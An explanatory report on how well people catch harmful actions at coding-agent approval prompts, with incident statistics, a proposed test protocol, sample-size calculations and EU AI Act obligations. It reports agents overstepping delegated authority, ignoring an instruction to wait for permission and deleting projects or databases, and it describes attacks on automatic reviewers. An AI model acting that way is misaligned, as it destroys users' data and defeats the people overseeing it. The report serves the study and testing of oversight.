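Hindsight makes all four accidents look easier to avoid than they were. Once people know the outcome, they can pick out the one decision that mattered among hundreds. Yue had weeks of evidence that the agent would wait for permission, and nothing had warned her that a larger inbox would make the software discard the instruction. Even the phrase "last point at which a person could have prevented the harm" depends on hindsight, since the people involved didn't know they had reached it.

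A fairer test is whether the operator could have known about the danger at the time. In a Hacker News discussion that dsr12 (2026) started about Grigorev's post, one reader called it "insane" to look at a plan after the changes had begun. This criticism is harsh but doesn't rely on hindsight, because the two steps were already meant to let the operator check the plan first. Crane's advice to check what a token can do does rely on hindsight, since Crane learned it from the accident.

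Suppose 1,000 developers each let an agent apply one plan unread, and one of them loses a database. The other 999 made the same decision, and nobody criticizes them. That is a reason to judge the unlucky developer less harshly, but it doesn't make the practice sensible. If reading a plan takes two minutes, all 1,000 could have read theirs in about 33 hours combined, which would be well worth the time if the database held years of records.

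### What larger collections of failures contain

Wang and colleagues collected 695 AI incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 failure modes, with some incidents belonging to several. They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453, the person took part in each exchange with the system. In the other 242, which they call high autonomy, the agent led and the person only delegated, approved or observed.

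| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | Agent does or reaches more than the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance | User can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 152 | 38 |
| Unclear agent role | User doesn't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
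| Insufficient control | User can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | Failure is visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 54 |
| Behavioral drift | Agent gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | User relies on the agent for support, judgment or work they once managed themselves | 54 | 5 |
| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
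| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or take over doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Those affected can't undo or correct the outcome | 42 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | User can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |

In the OpenClaw accident, an attempt to intervene failed. In the PocketOS deletion, there was too little time to intervene, and in the Kiro outage, the agent had too much authority. But much of the collection has little to do with supervising agents. It includes chatbots that posed as therapists and an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty apartment.

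None of the 12 modes is an operator's approval of a harmful action. Wang and colleagues discuss four ways approval steps fail: the agent may skip the step, the step may be missing for the one action that matters, the agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, or the approval may become a rubber stamp. For rubber-stamping, they cite earlier research rather than an accident from their collection. Incident reports seldom record what was on the screen when somebody clicked, so such failures would be hard to find in the databases even if they were common.

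Zhong and colleagues studied more relevant evidence, 290 reports of misused file access from February 2024 to March 2026. They traced causes to the AI model in 168 reports, to the software around it in 218, and to user review in 105. These counts add up to more than 290 because many reports had several causes. For instance, a faulty command from the model may get past a weak filter and then past the user.

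Most of the 105 reports don't describe someone who misjudged a prompt. Of these reports, 80 involved automatic approval and only 31, about 11% of the whole collection, involved an uninformative prompt. One of the 31 concerned a request to run `python3 setup.py`. No category covers users who saw a clear warning and approved anyway. The researchers also excluded cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action, so their collection can't be used to estimate how common those are.

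Only 158 of the 290 reports describe incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 describe demonstrations of an attack, and 83 describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage.

Operators made some harmful decisions well before the harm occurred. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An analyst who examined only the final command would miss the user's earlier decision.

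*Babysitting AI Agents* looks at unmet user expectations rather than damage. The researchers used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled delegated work in a way the user didn't want. They found 6,623 examples in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The largest category, with 15.4% of the examples, was agents that kept running without making progress. Another 7.5% involved agents that went beyond the task, and 4.2% involved agents that took a consequential step without asking. Only 1.2% were complaints about needless requests for permission, which is surprising given how many people turn permission prompts off. Perhaps users don't bother to post about a nuisance they can avoid with one setting.

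The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to respond to written examples of these failures. Participants expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice. The most common long-term change they described (36%) was giving the agent better instructions, which is the kind of safeguard Yue relied on. For failures where an agent overstepped its authority, participants more often proposed changing its permissions, which would have protected her inbox.

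### Why published accidents cannot give rates

The number of published accidents depends on three things that nobody has measured together:

published accidents = sessions × accidents per session × share of accidents published.

Suppose people run 10 million sessions with one agent and have an accident in 1 of every 100,000. If they publish a tenth of their accidents, the public sees ten. Another agent has an accident in 1 of every 20,000 sessions, five times the rate of the first, but people run only a million sessions with it. At the same rate of publication, the public sees five. Anyone who compared only the two totals would wrongly conclude that the second agent is safer.

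Zhong and colleagues' collection includes 97 reports about Claude Code, 61 about Codex and 37 about Cursor. Readers can't use these counts to rank the products by safety, because the counts also depend on how many people use each product and where they complain. About 71% of the reports came from GitHub, where software developers discuss faults in public.

The databases are incomplete even as records of what people have published. Among 20 incidents from one and 16 from the other with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. Wang and colleagues also missed some relevant entries within the databases. They checked 280 of the 2,775 entries that their search had excluded and found 23 that belonged in their collection. At that rate, they missed about 230, so their 695 incidents are roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones in the two databases.

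*Babysitting AI Agents* tests whether the number of complaints reflects people's experience by ranking the 23 failures twice, first by how often they appeared on Reddit and then by how many of the 73 users had experienced them. The correlation between the rankings was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, so the second ranking is rough, which would make any real relationship look weaker. People's memories were also an unreliable guide to their experience. Thirteen of 16 participants had met an agent that was excessively positive toward them, yet nobody mentioned this when first asked to recall a failure.

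These collections also omit harmful requests that operators refuse at approval prompts, because a refused request causes no accident to report. A group of operators who refused 99% of harmful requests and a group who refused 1% would both appear only through the requests they approved.

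## What a summative test of an approval interface must measure

A company can distinguish operators who refuse 99% of harmful requests from operators who refuse 1% only by showing them requests that it knows to be harmful and counting the refusals. It can do this in a summative test, the final test of a finished interface. The protocol below is for an imaginary company that sells a coding agent and wants to know whether its approval prompt is good enough to release.

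### People, stakes and workload

The company recruits people who already supervise coding agents, gives them the same training its customers get, and records whether each can read shell commands.

Ideally, each participant works on a disposable copy of one of their own projects, so that the test can show whether the prompt leads them to use what they know about the project. If confidentiality rules this out, they can spend the first hour or two building something in a staged project.

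Participants also need something to lose. The company can promise a bonus for a feature that works at the end of the session, so a command that deletes the project would put the bonus at risk. The bonus should shrink if they finish late, because people who lose nothing by refusing will probably refuse more often than an operator with a deadline. The software can change just the text displayed on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, so no dangerous command has to run. Everyone should receive the full bonus in the end, whatever they answered.

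The number of prompts in the test should match what the product generates in ordinary use. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending every action to that reviewer is less safe than sending only some. Because the fatigue is simulated, the model can't establish how many prompts are too many for real reviewers. It does suggest that a product that prompts five times a session and one that prompts 300 times should each be tested at its own rate. If participants answered the same number of prompts with both products, the test would hide the main advantage of the one that prompts less.

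### One harmful request, without warning

Each participant sees only one harmful request, because anyone who caught one would start looking for others. The software randomly assigns participants to see it after either five or 50 harmless prompts, so that a lower catch rate in the late group can't be explained by differences in who was assigned to it. People who give up before the fiftieth prompt will be missing from the late group only, so the company has to report how many gave up.

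A rate of 1 harmful request in 51 is more realistic than the 1 in 2 that Hossain and colleagues used, but it is still far too high if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in real use. At that real-use rate, the company would have to show people about 100,000 prompts to observe 100 answers to harmful ones. Since people miss more of what they rarely see, even a test with 1 in 51 will probably make the interface look better than it is.

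Participants know they are in a study of a coding agent, but they learn only afterwards that it measured how they answered a dangerous request. Warning them would probably change the result a good deal. In an online game about approving commands, players let through a third of the threats in 40,000 plays, according to *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a post on the software blog scalex.dev. Anthropic's testers, who didn't know what the study measured, let through about six in seven. The people and the commands also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the warning alone.

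It can also be hard to say which requests are harmful. Several of the game's prompts were controversial because players lacked the context to judge them. Reading a shell's settings file, for example, exposes passwords only if the user keeps them there. Before the test, people who know the project should agree that each planted request would do harm.

Some of the planted requests should be blatant, such as a command that deletes the whole project, and others plausible, such as the clean-up script that also empties a folder of customers' documents. The company should report the results for the two kinds separately, because blatant requests test whether people are reading at all, while plausible ones test whether the screen gives them enough information to understand what they read. Some requests should also include a misleading note from the agent.

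### What to count

The company needs to count wrongful denials as well as unsafe approvals, so each session also includes several harmless requests that resemble the harmful one, such as a clean-up script that empties only the `build` and `cache` folders. Refusals of these requests are more informative than refusals of routine prompts, because a person who rejects every deletion will catch the harmful request but wrongly refuse the harmless ones.

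The company must also count harmful actions that run without a prompt. Suppose one product asks about every action, and operators approve 80% of the harmful ones. A second product asks about only half of the harmful actions and lets the rest run, and its operators approve 30% of those they see. The unsafe approval rate falls from 80% to 30%, but the share of harmful actions that run falls only from 80% to 65% (50% without a prompt and 15% after approval). The approval rate therefore greatly overstates the improvement. Yan's study of standing rules avoided this problem by scoring whether each action ran, however the decision was made.

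The session ends a few minutes after the harmful request, while participants still remember it. The moderator asks everyone who approved the request what they expected the command to do, first from memory and then with the prompt on the screen, and only afterwards explains that it was harmful. People who refused also need an interview, because they may have refused without noticing the harm. In a study by Tang and colleagues, some participants supervising a browser agent avoided traps they had never noticed.

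### How many people the test needs

If none of *n* participants approves the harmful request, the highest unsafe approval rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a company tests 15 people, the FDA's minimum, and none of them makes an unsafe approval, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of unsafe approvals is 18%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 people and no unsafe approvals. It can decide in advance to tolerate one or two, but then it needs more people.

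| Unsafe approvals tolerated | People needed to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A good interface can easily fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, the chance that 299 people make no error is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. Even at a true error rate of 0.1%, the interface would fail about one time in four.

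Comparing two groups, such as Anthropic's early and late testers with their catch rates of 17% and 5%, takes a different calculation. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. Here *p̄* is 0.11. The first term in the brackets is 0.867 and the second is 0.365, and their sum squared is 1.518. Dividing by 0.12² gives 105.4, so each group needs 106 people.

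Smaller differences need far larger groups. The table assumes that each person answers one harmful request.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals of 55.0% and 24.2% (Hossain and colleagues' description and consequence screens) | 39 |
| Catch rates of 17% and 5% (early and late in a session) | 106 |
| Unsafe approvals of 10% and 5% | 435 |
| Unsafe approvals of 32.5% and 24.2% (Hossain and colleagues' log and consequence screens) | About 460 |

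When a test asks each person about several harmful requests, answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so they add less information than answers from different people. If each person answers *m* requests and the correlation between any two of their answers is *ρ*, the answers carry 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) as much information as the same number of independent answers. With six requests and a correlation of 0.2, that is half, so 120 answers from 20 people carry as much information as 60 from 60 people. Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for this correlation.

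The company also needs enough data to show that a new screen doesn't cause many more wrongful denials. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this. Hossain and colleagues estimated that their consequence screen lowered approvals of harmless requests by 1.7 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 10.9 points to a rise of 7.5. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a loss of more than five points. If the true approval rate for harmless requests is about 87% on both screens, ruling out a five-point loss with the same 80% chance of success and a one-sided 5% test takes about 560 independent answers per screen. Sessions with dozens of harmless prompts will supply these answers much faster than they supply answers to harmful prompts.

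### Setting the pass mark

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. To apply this measure, the company could compare the operators' results with a fixed limit based on the severity of the harm, with the results of an automatic reviewer, or with the results of no review at all. It should choose the standard before the test, because the same result can pass one and fail another.

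A limit based on severity is the strictest. Its categories could come from Anthropic's severity scale, which runs from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code). The limit on unsafe approvals might be 10% for harms near the bottom of the scale and 1% for harms near the top.

How much a 1% limit protects people depends on how often the agent proposes such actions. Suppose customers' agents make 10 million requests a month, and one in a million would destroy data that nobody can restore. If operators approve 86% of these destructive requests, they approve about nine a month. If they approve 1%, they approve about one every ten months. The company could argue for a looser limit if its agent rarely proposes anything so harmful, but it would be relying on an estimate that may change with the next model. For much the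 same reason, the FDA doesn't consider probability when it selects critical tasks.

No approval screen described so far would meet a 1% limit. Even with the consequence screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. A severity standard therefore favors removing the agent's dangerous powers, or making their effects reversible, over asking someone for permission.

Comparing the approval prompt with automatic review favors replacing the prompt, at least when the harmful requests are blatant. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the commands in its experiment. But different test cases can produce a very different result. On the deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier version of the same reviewer missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8% of those it should have allowed, according to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's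 Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* People might do badly on those tasks too, so the test must give the operators and the reviewer the same requests to judge.

The most important measure in this comparison is how many harmful actions the operators stop that the reviewer would have let through. Operators could do worse than the reviewer overall and still be worth asking if they caught different harmful actions. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding form of oversight "synergy", in which people and AI together do better than either alone. Anthropic's testers caught very little that the reviewer missed.

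A comparison with no review favors keeping the prompt, since almost any interface that leads to an occasional refusal, even one with a catch rate of 13.6%, will beat one that never prompts. To make the comparison fair, the company has to include the time operators spend answering prompts. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and operators catch 13.6% of those, they answer about 7,350 prompts for each harmful request they catch. At five seconds a prompt, that is about ten hours of work, so the prompts are worthwhile only if the average harm they prevent is worse than losing those ten hours. Wrongful denials would raise that threshold.

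For irreversible harm, a limit based on severity is best, because the other two standards would let a company release an interface that fails most of the time. For lesser harm, it is reasonable to keep the prompt only where operators add enough to automatic review to justify their time.

Researchers increasingly doubt that people can approve each action. In May 2026, AI safety researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the consensus report that followed. A companion report on agents concludes that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions. It recommends that people decide at fixed points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and that developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. The contributors include employees of companies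 that sell agents and would benefit from fewer prompts, but the experiments on operators also support the report's conclusion.

Operators tend to be less alert when a system is more reliable, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum. This is a problem for relaxing approval as agents improve. An agent's good record is not evidence that the remaining prompts work, so the company still has to test them with people.

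### Updates and test prompts in live use

A summative test covers one version of a product. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) leaves open how often a company should repeat such tests, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. For a coding agent, changes to the approval prompt's wording, layout or answer options clearly should trigger a new test, as should a change of model if the model writes the notes that operators read.

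An update can improve average performance and still introduce new failures. Anthropic strengthened its automatic reviewer against attacks devised by Apollo Research. On a new set of attacks, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. A retest should therefore include requests from the previous test as well as new ones.

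Repeating the full test for every update quickly becomes expensive. A company that released an update every three weeks and tested 212 people each time would need almost 3,700 participants a year. It could instead run the full test a few times a year and occasionally show real customers a fake dangerous request between tests.

These live test prompts have several advantages. Operators see them while doing their own work, with their own files and deadlines, and harmful requests stay about as rare as usual. If 10,000 operators each saw one test prompt per quarter, the company could measure a quarterly catch rate of 14% to within about 0.7 percentage points. An operator who approved a test prompt could explain why right away.

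But secret tests would deceive customers through a tool they rely on for safety. An operator who had seen a few might mistake a real dangerous request for another test and approve it to see what happens. A fault in the testing software could also run a real command. And if employers received the results, operators might try to protect their records by refusing harmless requests.

Test prompts are acceptable if operators have agreed to them, no action runs whichever answer they give, the software reveals the test immediately afterwards, and employers can't see individual results. People who agree may be more careful than those who don't, and knowing about the tests may make them more alert, so the measured catch rate wouldn't apply to everyone else. The extra alertness would at least benefit the people taking part. Without operators' consent, a company should test only paid participants.

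### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. Its human oversight rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers only "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medicine. An agent that tidies a website's files wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably would.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) adds that Article 26 requires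 organizations using such a system to assign its oversight to trained and competent staff with enough authority. It also cites draft Commission guidelines under which adding a person who can't overturn the output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class.

Article 14 sets no limit on unsafe approvals and describes no test. A product could give operators every power the article lists and still protect them badly. Anthropic's testers were able to refuse the dangerous command, but 86% of them approved it. Operators may also be aware of automation bias without resisting it, just as the developers who knew of security incidents with agents checked requests no more closely than others did.

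Langer and colleagues contrast two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have been told about automation bias, which is cheap but doesn't show that oversight works. Researchers could instead watch staff oversee the system and count the errors they catch. This tests oversight directly, but it takes money and expertise, and the results may not carry over to other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists and adding tests where a checklist is inconclusive. A checklist will nearly always be inconclusive for approval prompts, because what matters is whether people read them. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine goes further, arguing that every high-risk use needs a test of whether people can oversee the system.

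Article 14 does not yet apply in practice. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page notes that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body.

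A technical standard could fill the gap the article leaves. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for one on human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the EU has formally recognized such a standard, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act.

The standard is still a draft, and its public consultation ends on 7 October 2026, according to the German standards institute's listing (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's table of contents includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias", so the final standard may well require some kind of test. However, the clause takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a protocol with sample sizes and a pass mark.
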